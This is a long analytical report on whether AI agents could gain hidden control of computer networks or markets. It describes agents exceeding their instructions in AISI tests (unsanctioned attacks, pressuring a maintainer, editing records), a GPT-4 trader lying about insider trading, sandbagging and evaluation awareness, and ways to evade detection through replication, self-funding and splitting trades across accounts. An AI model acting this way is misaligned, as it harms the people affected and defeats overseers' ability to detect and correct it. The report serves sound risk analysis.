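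Anthropic tried to answer the point about computing power in October 2026. It reported experiments in which cheap internet-connected devices pooled their power to run AI models, and projected that small models could copy themselves without help by the end of the year, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration", as Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* reported. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, only slightly later than Anthropic's projection. Spreading through badly protected televisions would still leave a model far from controlling the entire internet.

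Amodei's forecast will be hard to judge. If no such botnet appears by September 2027, a swarm might still have been able to build one, or safeguards might have prevented it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That view is reasonable, but it makes the forecast even harder to judge. A testable version would include how many devices the swarm would hold, for how long, and against what removal efforts.

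The forecast drew renewed attention during the outages of November 2026, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found that neither officials nor the companies had reported evidence of malicious AI activity. The outages also came about two months after an essay that gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months.

### How much a story can prove

A detailed story is easier to imagine than a vague one, and this can make it seem more likely. In fact each new detail is another thing that has to come true, so a detail can never make a story more probable. Suppose someone predicts that an AI agent will gain hidden control of the invented bank's payments in five steps:

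1. The agent copies itself to computers outside its developer's control.
2. It gets enough money to keep running.
3. It gains access to a company that supplies the bank's software.
4. It uses that access to influence payments.
5. Nobody notices for a year.

If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance and none affects the others, the whole story has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent. The chances multiply, as they did for the four findings needed to show hidden control. A listener who finds every step plausible may be surprised that the overall chance is so low.

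But the steps probably affect one another. An agent skilled enough to complete the first step is more likely to manage the rest. If the first step has a 50 per cent chance, and each later step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario rises to about 20 per cent. One step can also make another less likely. If the agent steals its money, the theft may bring in investigators. If that cuts the chance of a year without discovery to 10 per cent, and the other four steps stay at 50, the chance of the whole scenario falls to about 0.6 per cent.

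The agent might also reach the same result by other routes, such as entering through a cloud provider or being given too much authority by the bank. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 1 in 32 chance of success (about 3 per cent), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27 per cent. If all ten begin with the same first step, the figure is about 24 per cent. Showing that agents cannot take that step would then rule out all ten routes.

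All these inputs are invented, so none of the results estimates the real danger. They show that "each step is a coin toss" is too little information to support either alarm or dismissal. Shared technology makes the calculation harder still. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few AI models underlie applications in many industries, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Failures at ten banks that use the same model are therefore not independent.

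Dubber and Lazar make the opposite complaint, that accounts of loss of control contain too little detail. They say AI safety researchers show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't explain how an AI with the wrong goals would cause large-scale damage. This gives governments little to act on. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, made much the same criticism of Amodei's forecast. He told Sabin that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept becomes reality.

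Dubber and Lazar describe a more concrete danger, in which states build AI cyber-weapons to attack power, fuel and water supplies and then fail to control them. States have a motive to build such weapons, which would not require superintelligence. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one. They considered the last stage, in which the weapon decides for itself how to carry out its mission, the least developed.

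The criticisms that scenarios are vague and that they are too specific to be likely are compatible if the purpose of a scenario is to find weak points rather than to predict. Bengio and colleagues list scenario planning and threat modelling among the ways to identify risks, and treat working out how large a risk is as a separate task. A fire drill that assumes a fire on the third floor can reveal a locked exit even if the third floor is no more likely to burn than any other.

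Detail is an advantage when used this way. If the five steps are independent, a safeguard that cuts the probability of any one of them from 50 per cent to 5 per cent makes that story ten times less likely, and the bank can choose whichever step is cheapest to block. Detail also lets researchers test specific steps, such as whether an agent in a closed network can copy itself or earn enough to pay for its computers.

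## Experiments on whether agents can spread, break in and pay their way

To gain hidden control over computer networks by itself, an agent would have to copy itself to machines its developer does not run, break into other people's systems, and pay for its computing or get someone else to pay. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has examined several of these abilities, mostly in simulations. Agents have become very good at breaking into systems, but there is much less evidence that they can cover their computing costs.

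### Copying itself

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. An agent trying to spread would therefore need to get hold of its weights, obtain money or computers, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, covers these four abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks include opening an account with a cloud-computing company and passing the kind of identity check that banks run on new customers. AISI ran the tests in closed environments and simulated outside services where it could.

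The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. But the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time scores about 52 per cent, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. An agent trying to stay hidden might not get ten attempts, since a failed one could alert somebody.

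The models handled cryptocurrency well and persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but all of them failed the identity check. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. *RepliBench*, the paper on the tests, concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were still best at getting money and computers, and worst at installing copies and holding on to the machines, which is the ability hidden control needs most. AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent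 would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

A later paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), tested several steps together. Researchers told an agent to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there, then left it to work without help. They recorded whether it found the model's files, copied them across and got the copy to answer requests. The agents running on Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen, a model that anyone can download, rather than their own.

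If an agent running on Claude spreads by copying Qwen, the copy is a different model from the one that broke in. An agent running on Qwen can copy its own model more easily, because it doesn't have to steal weights that are already public. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts such open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, developers who guard their weights well will delay self-replication by highly capable agents, but not prevent it.

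### Breaking in

AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires an agent to complete a 32-step attack on a company network that Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* described as small and weakly defended. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions cautioned that it could not confirm these rates with AISI's own publication. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

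Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 7 to 65 per cent for three successes and 26 to 88 per cent for six, so Mythos Preview's improvement between April and May could be luck. The improvement since the previous year is harder to attribute to luck, because according to AISI's *Trends Report*, models then could often reach the first of nine targets in a range but seldom the second or third.

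AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the most protected part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the true success rate were below 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5 per cent, so this result is much firmer than the earlier ones.

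Breaking in was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff were watching for intruders or trying to remove them. For claims about hidden control, the lack of security staff is the most important of these limitations, because an attacker that succeeds in 15 hours on an unmonitored network might fail within the first hour at a bank with security staff on duty overnight. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were not evidence that a model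 could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Zero Energy also had a narrow goal, and the run ended when the model recovered one administrator's credential. To control the invented bank's payments, an AI system would have to use such access for months, through password changes, software updates and audits, without anyone tracing it.

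### Going beyond the task

In Zero Energy and the copying experiment, the agents did what people had told them to do, but two other AISI studies found agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned.

The first case was an accident. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

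In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3 per cent) involved unsanctioned actions. These percentages are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files they could reuse. Later agents found and used these.

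Those accounts were the closest that any agent in these tests came to keeping resources. They outlasted the run that created them and helped agents that had never been in contact with the agent in that run. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July before AISI noticed it, and staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI specialises in testing AI, but it had no monitoring designed to watch these runs as they happened.

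The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that they were pursuing influence for its own sake. The instructions partly explain their behaviour. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going outside the permitted area. AISI doesn't think these problems fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even with correct instructions.

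Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That explanation fits the July study poorly, because AISI does not sell models and the report exposed failures in AISI's own security.

AISI followed this with a deliberate test, which it reported on 28 September. This time it simulated the whole internet and counted how often an agent completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the filters. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

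GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This differs from ignoring the rules, because the model sought permission but accepted an inadequate answer.

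The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the model as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both could be true, because AISI tested one kind of attack with the filters off, and a model can do worse on that while doing better across a broad set of tests. AISI's result matters more for the invented bank, because an agent could reach the bank through its software supplier.

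The missing safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran under the instructions and software it uses for its public products, ITWeb reported. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but even a much smaller effect would make AISI's percentages a bad estimate of what an ordinary customer's agent will do. The percentages are a better guide to agents inside AI companies and testing institutes, where staff sometimes turn safeguards off, and to open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

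### Earning a living

An agent that rents its own computers needs an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, studied what it would take for an AI system to keep itself running without human involvement. They work at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley. A self-sovereign agent, as ITWeb summarises their definition, meets four requirements:

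1. It earns revenue.
2. It holds the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses.
3. It buys its own computing power.
4. It replicates, so that closing one copy does not end it.

The wallet would hold cryptocurrency, which in practice belongs to whoever has the keys, so the agent would avoid the bank identity checks that models failed in RepliBench. The formal definition also requires the agent to work without real-time supervision and to adapt when conditions change.

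Qu and colleagues express two of the conditions as inequalities. An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term is the money the agent wastes on failed attempts. The agent's line of copies survives if new copies appear faster than people shut the old ones down. If the agent starts four copies a day and cloud companies close five, the line will eventually die out, however much money the agent has.

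Few tests come close to the first condition. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that gives agents complete freelance projects such as animation and architectural design, a leading agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Qu and colleagues also cite a report from the same year of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Others have built agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency. Agents can improve quickly from one model to the next, as when GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor always did, so the two 2025 results shouldn't be taken as the limit of what agents can earn at the end of 2026.

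Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite newer projects, such as Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. But an agent that earns money may still not cover its costs. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues noted that no thorough test measured revenue and costs together, and they found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Small mistakes build up over a long job, and an agent that tries to improve itself can get worse at things it used to do well.

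Qu and colleagues mention a system that costs about one dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that price, running the blogging agent continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving it roughly $32 for all other expenses. The median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy is, by coincidence, also $168. The agent would have to save for more than five weeks to pay for one such attack, and it would also need access to a model without safeguards.

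Renting hardware on a larger scale is harder to pay for. One AI chip rented around the clock at a dollar an hour costs $8,760 a year. Prices depend on the chip and the contract, and the three prices below are illustrative, not quotations from any supplier.

| Rent per chip per hour | 10 chips for a year | 1,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $87,600 | $8.76 million |
| $3 | $262,800 | $26.28 million |
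| $5 | $438,000 | $43.8 million |

If the blogging agent earned $200 every week, it would take in $10,400 a year and have $1,640 left after running costs of a dollar an hour. At $3 per chip-hour, renting ten chips for a year would take the profits of about 160 such agents, and renting a thousand would take the profits of about 16,000. Those 16,000 agents would publish more than 32 million posts between them, which would presumably lower the price of a post.

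An agent with more profitable work would do better, and one that stole would not have to cover its costs from what it earned. As ITWeb pointed out, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used machines that other people were paying for, and they earned nothing and bought no computing power. But theft also makes an agent more likely to be discovered.

A wallet and a cloud account are easy to buy, but it is harder to find a customer who will keep paying an agent more than it costs to run. ITWeb is therefore too quick to argue that only "four procurement decisions" separate today's misbehaving agents from ones that nobody can switch off, on the grounds that each of the four requirements is already on sale.

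Hidden control does not require self-sovereignty. The invented bank pays for its overnight agent's computing, so the agent could influence payments for years without earning any money. A self-sovereign agent also would not have to be hidden or hostile. It could sell translations under its own name and obey the law. Qu and colleagues suggest that someone might launch one for profit or as an open experiment, and Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* distinguishes agents that own themselves from agents that have gone rogue.

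### Ability, inclination and knowing that it is a test

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe experiments on replication and related abilities as early evidence about "specific component capabilities", not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. AISI designed RepliBench with the same limit in mind. A model that fails at a necessary step probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes every step separately may still fail to put them together. As models improve, tests like these become less reassuring, but they don't prove that the danger is real.

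An agent's ability to do these things also doesn't show that it is inclined to do them. The July and September studies provide some evidence of inclination, since nobody asked for those attacks, but the agents in July already had a hacking task and were looking for a way to finish it. None of the tests followed an agent through a year of ordinary work in a payments office to see whether it kept access it no longer needed.

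Inclination is especially hard to measure because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Test environments can contain many clues. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in a closed test environment that worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

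A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, but by December 2025 it had not detected a model doing so unprompted during a test. Its detection methods became less accurate on a complex task with tools, partly because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine mistake. In RepliBench, some models noticed that their surroundings were simulated and refused to continue, which would have lowered their scores.

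The bias can also go the other way. A model that thinks no real people are involved might do things it would otherwise refuse to do. AISI could not establish how far the Mythos 5 agent in July understood that the maintainer was real. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September study.

The size of the problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation in exactly half of its September runs. If it attacked in 50 per cent of those runs and in 8.4 per cent of the others, the overall rate would be 29.2 per cent. If it attacked in 8.4 per cent of the runs where it recognised the simulation and in 50 per cent of the others, the overall rate would again be 29.2 per cent. The rate to expect outside a test would be 8.4 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. (Only the 29.2 per cent is a real measurement.)

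Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by reading the transcripts and sorting the runs by whether the model wrote that it suspected a test. This works only when models write down their suspicions. After revising its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It said readers should weigh that lack of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

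## Markets: what simulations and trading records show

Financial markets are a useful place to look for hidden influence by AI because exchanges record what traders do even when nobody is running a test. An AI agent would also have reasons to trade, since profits could pay for its computers if it had to fund itself, and a large shareholding could give it a say in how a company operates.

Algorithms already accounted for more than half of US share trading in 2017 (Davey, *The Financial World of AI*, 2017), but few of them resembled the agents that people now worry about. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) found that trading firms widely used older techniques such as decision trees, and that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widespread. Most of the evidence on what such models might do therefore comes from simulations.

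### Algorithms that learn to collude

Economists first studied the problem in product pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market. The algorithms consistently learned to charge above the competitive level without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing any rival that undercut the others, then gradually returning to cooperation.

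Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether the same thing could happen in securities trading. It should be harder there, because a trader sees the market price but not its rivals' orders. In their simulation, two AI speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. A "noise trader" buys and sells at random, and other investors respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, without knowing who placed which. The process then repeats with a new asset.

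A simplified example shows why the speculators could gain by holding back. Suppose the asset is worth £24 more than usual, and each share they buy raises its price by £1.

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit per share | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B buy 8 each | £16 | £8 | £64 | £64 |
| A and B buy 6 each | £12 | £12 | £72 | £72 |
| A buys 9, B buys 6 | £15 | £9 | £81 | £54 |

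Buying eight each is the competitive outcome, since neither speculator can do better by changing its order alone. Both earn more if they buy six each, but then A can make an extra £9 by buying nine. If B responds by buying eight for the next two periods, the most A can earn in each of them is £64 instead of £72. A therefore loses £16 over those two periods, which is more than the £9 it gained by cheating.

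Human traders might settle this with a phone call. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. They used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a score for every action in every situation and updates the score after each attempt:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score available next period)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ sets how much future profits count. Dou and colleagues mostly used 0.01 for α and 0.95 for ρ. Each algorithm chose among 15 order sizes based on the previous price and the previous and current asset values, which gives a table of 46,500 scores. It often chose at random at first, to explore, and later nearly always chose the order size with the highest score.

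The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until no algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. In the example above, an average profit of £70 would score 0.75. Average profits were above the competitive level for every amount of random trading they tried.

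The algorithms reached this result in two ways. The first was a "price-trigger" strategy, which they learned when there was little random trading and many investors responded only to price. Each algorithm avoided trading aggressively as long as the price stayed moderate. A large price movement suggested that someone had traded aggressively, and both algorithms then did so for a while, in effect as a punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

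In noisier markets, prices revealed too little for that to work, but the algorithms still ended up trading cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order has a score of 10 and a smaller order has a score of 9.5. One very bad result, worth −90, cuts the large order's score to 9. The algorithm switches to the smaller order and rarely tries the large one again, so the large order's score stays too low. An equally lucky result, worth 110, would raise the score to 11, but the algorithm would then keep placing large orders until ordinary results brought the score back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it affects large orders most.

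Both kinds of collusion made it harder for others to trade without moving the price and left prices further from the asset's true value. Adding speculators reduced the collusion.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. He is right that the word suggests a plot, but the extra profits are the same whatever they are called. They are a problem for regulators because, as Dou and colleagues point out, competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, and here they would find neither.

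A more technical dispute is whether better algorithms would behave this way. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) reports no consensus on whether collusion emerges naturally among algorithms, and cites work that attributes high profits to crude exploration methods. The "artificial stupidity" result seems especially open to that criticism. But a revised version of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes several studies in which more modern methods also led to high prices. In one, from 2026, this took much less training than standard Q-learning needs.

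Training length also matters for real markets. If each period lasted one second and the market opened for six and a half hours on 252 days a year, 20 million periods would take about 3.4 years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. Firms can avoid the wait by training their algorithms in simulated markets, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But the experiment trained the algorithms against each other, which rival funds would not normally do. The study is a working paper that had not been through peer review, although the *American Economic Review* had asked for it to be revised and resubmitted.

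If real trading algorithms did this, they would influence prices without anyone having authorized it and perhaps without anyone knowing, which is part of what hidden control means. But the profits would go to the firms that own the algorithms, and those firms could switch them off at any time. An investigator would also have no secret messages to find. The best evidence would come from the algorithms themselves, because an investigator with copies could make one trade aggressively in a simulation and see whether the others punished it.

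### A model that hid an illegal trade

A 2023 simulation comes closer to the popular idea of a deceitful AI trader. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, describe how researchers had GPT-4 analyse share trades and told it that insider trading was unacceptable. When it then received an illegal tip about a share, it traded on the tip and lied about this to its overseers.

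The experiment shows that a trading model could deceive its manager without being told to. It was one staged situation, so it cannot show how often any model would do this at work, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In the terms used for the invented bank, the model overstepped and then lied, but it kept no lasting influence.

The researchers could recognise the lie because they had supplied the tip. An exchange would have seen only an ordinary purchase. To find the offence in a real market, an investigator would have to link the purchase to the message that prompted it, which the trading firm would hold.

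The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that if firms gave advanced trading models more autonomy, the models might learn that they make more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. They might also collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending it or knowing about it. The Bank presented these as possibilities and did not claim to have seen either one.

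People can also have a motive to create stress in a market, which Danielsson and Uthemann note can be very profitable for anyone who knows it is coming. They expect the most common malicious users of AI to be employees of financial firms who take care to stay within the law. They also argue that AI will easily evade oversight because the financial system is too complex for the authorities to monitor. That is plausible for a single trade but less so for a long campaign, because an agent planning one would have to predict the same complex system.

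More recently the Bank has focused on AI agents that all act alike. In April 2026 it was planning to test whether AI trading agents would "herd" and so worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, discussed AI agents in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She was worried that agents could respond identically to the same signal without any of them behaving irrationally, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). She also said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported.

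Herding would be easy to mistake for hidden control. If 300 accounts at 40 firms sold the same bond within a second, they might appear to have a single controller even if the firms had only bought the same model or trained different models on the same data. To argue for a common controller, an investigator would need evidence that herding could not explain, such as accounts that acted together without a common signal to react to.

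### Why size works against secrecy

Anyone who buys a lot of something pushes its price up, and anyone who sells a lot pushes it down. Researchers have found that the average effect follows a simple rule in many different markets. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives it as:

price impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Q is the total amount the trader buys or sells, including all the small orders into which traders usually divide a large one. V is the amount the whole market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility, or the typical size of a day's price change, and Y is a constant of roughly 1.

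Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the rule on eight years of trading in every frequently traded share on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The rule predicts an exponent of 0.5 on Q / V. They found an average of 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in their method. Y averaged 0.84 across shares. Researchers still don't agree on why the rule holds, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

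If a share has a daily volatility of 2 per cent and Y is 1, an agent that buys 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by 2 × √0.01, or 0.2 per cent. Buying 10 per cent moves it by about 0.6 per cent.

These movements are small compared with an ordinary day's change of 2 per cent, so nobody could spot one by looking at a single day's prices. But if an investigator knows that the agent buys every day, they can average the price changes over many days, and the random part tends to cancel out. The investigator needs about 4 × V / Q days of data for the agent's effect to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance.

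| Agent's share of daily volume | Average effect on price | Days of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 4,000 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 400 |
| 10% | 0.63% | 40 |

A larger trader can be detected in price data much sooner than a small one. A small trader could go undetected for years, but it would also have little influence on the price. An investigator usually would not know on which days the agent was buying, and so would need more data than one who did.

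Trading in bulk also costs money. If £1 billion of the share trades each day, an agent buying 10 per cent of that spends £100 million. Its buying raises the price, so on average it pays about 0.42 per cent more than the starting price, or roughly £420,000 extra. When it sells, it pushes the price back down. An agent that moved prices only by trading in bulk would therefore tend to lose money, unless it had placed a bet elsewhere that paid off when the price moved, and that bet would also leave a record.

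*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the rule applies only to orders that are neither very fast nor very slow and that make up a small enough share of market volume. It therefore can't be trusted for an agent that tries to buy most of what the market trades in a day. A careful agent also has several ways to make itself harder to find.

It could hide its effect by trading slowly. Under the formula, spreading an order over 100 days does not reduce the order's total effect, although in real data the way a trader executes an order makes some difference. But the share's price would typically move by about 20 per cent (2 × √100) over 100 days for other reasons, so an effect of 0.63 per cent would be too small to distinguish.

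An AI system could trade through many accounts. Ten accounts that each buy 1 per cent of the day's volume have the same combined effect on the price as one account that buys 10 per cent, because orders in the same direction add together before the square root applies, as *Co-impact* (2018) explains. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports this with Tokyo data. Imaginary large orders, assembled from real trades after the traders' identities were shuffled, had the same effect on prices as real large orders. Dividing an order among accounts does not hide its effect on the price, but it makes it much harder to tell who is responsible.

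An agent could also work through people. A fund manager might place its orders in return for a share of the profits, and the exchange would see a licensed professional trading through his usual account. The plan's weakness is that the manager knows about it and might tell someone.

Market structure can also help conceal trading activity. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a standard economic model in which a trader with private information hides its orders among those of people trading for unrelated reasons. Some trading venues, known as dark pools, hide orders until after the trade.

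### Two failures that left full records

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how hard it can be to establish a cause even when the orders are on record. US share prices plunged that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The US securities and futures regulators published a joint report less than five months later. It focused on an investment company whose automated program had been selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on future share prices.

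In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same futures market by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, but his plea did not establish how much he contributed to the crash, which people still dispute.

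The exchange had records of his orders from the day he placed them, but they could not directly show his intention, because honest traders cancel orders all the time. Investigators had to infer it from the pattern of his trading and from evidence outside the market.

Fast automated traders amplified the crash but did not start it, according to a study that Aldridge cites. The big seller, the spoofer and the fast traders may all have contributed, but nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them to see what changes. For the same reason, proof that an AI agent had traded during the crash would not show how much of it the agent caused.

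The loss at Knight Capital was much easier to explain. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading firm's deployment of new software started the wrong program. According to Davey, this was testing software, and it sent millions of bad orders into the market. Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes, nearly four times its 2011 profit.

The cause was easy to trace because the orders came from Knight's own systems, the trouble began right after a software change, and Knight had the code and a strong reason to find the fault. A hidden agent would avoid giving investigators any of these advantages if it could. But anyone who saw only the orders would have found the first few minutes as ambiguous as the outage at the invented bank.

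### What an audit trail contains

After such events, investigators use records called an audit trail. The Tokyo data that Sato and Kanazawa studied are a very complete example. They record every order for every share on the exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, including which "virtual server" it came through.

Even so, the researchers had to work out who the traders were. One trader can have several virtual servers, so they grouped the servers into likely "trading desks". The exchange reassigned the identifiers when it upgraded its system in 2015, so the researchers had to treat the periods before and after as separate datasets. They also had to guess which orders belonged to the same decision. They assumed that consecutive market orders from one trader in the same direction were parts of a larger order.

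Complete records are valuable because ordinary trade data leave out failed orders. Aldridge describes a study of the London Stock Exchange that used all messages between traders and the exchange, including failed orders. The study found frequent races between fast traders that lasted only millionths of a second. An investigator looking for spoofing also needs records of orders that never became trades.

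An audit trail of this kind can show which account placed an order and when, but not whether a person or a model made the decision, or why. European Union rules go a little further and require investment firms to report which person or algorithm was responsible for a trade. But the firm supplies that label itself, and the label doesn't show what instructions an algorithm had or whether it was following them. To find that out, an investigator would need the firm's own logs and, if the trader was an AI agent, its transcripts.

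The firm may also not know why its model traded. In a 2024 survey that the Bank of England cites, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Bank also warned that the effects of AI may not appear immediately in market data. The absence of odd price movements is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Odd market movements are also weak evidence if nobody can examine them. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* reports that several Western financial institutions noticed unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025, which suggested someone had corrupted the data their models used. The article doesn't name the institutions or markets, and says the details remain confidential. If the story is true, the firms should have order records and copies of the corrupted data. Until they let someone independent examine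 these, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was an attack or a faulty data feed.

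## Documented incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions

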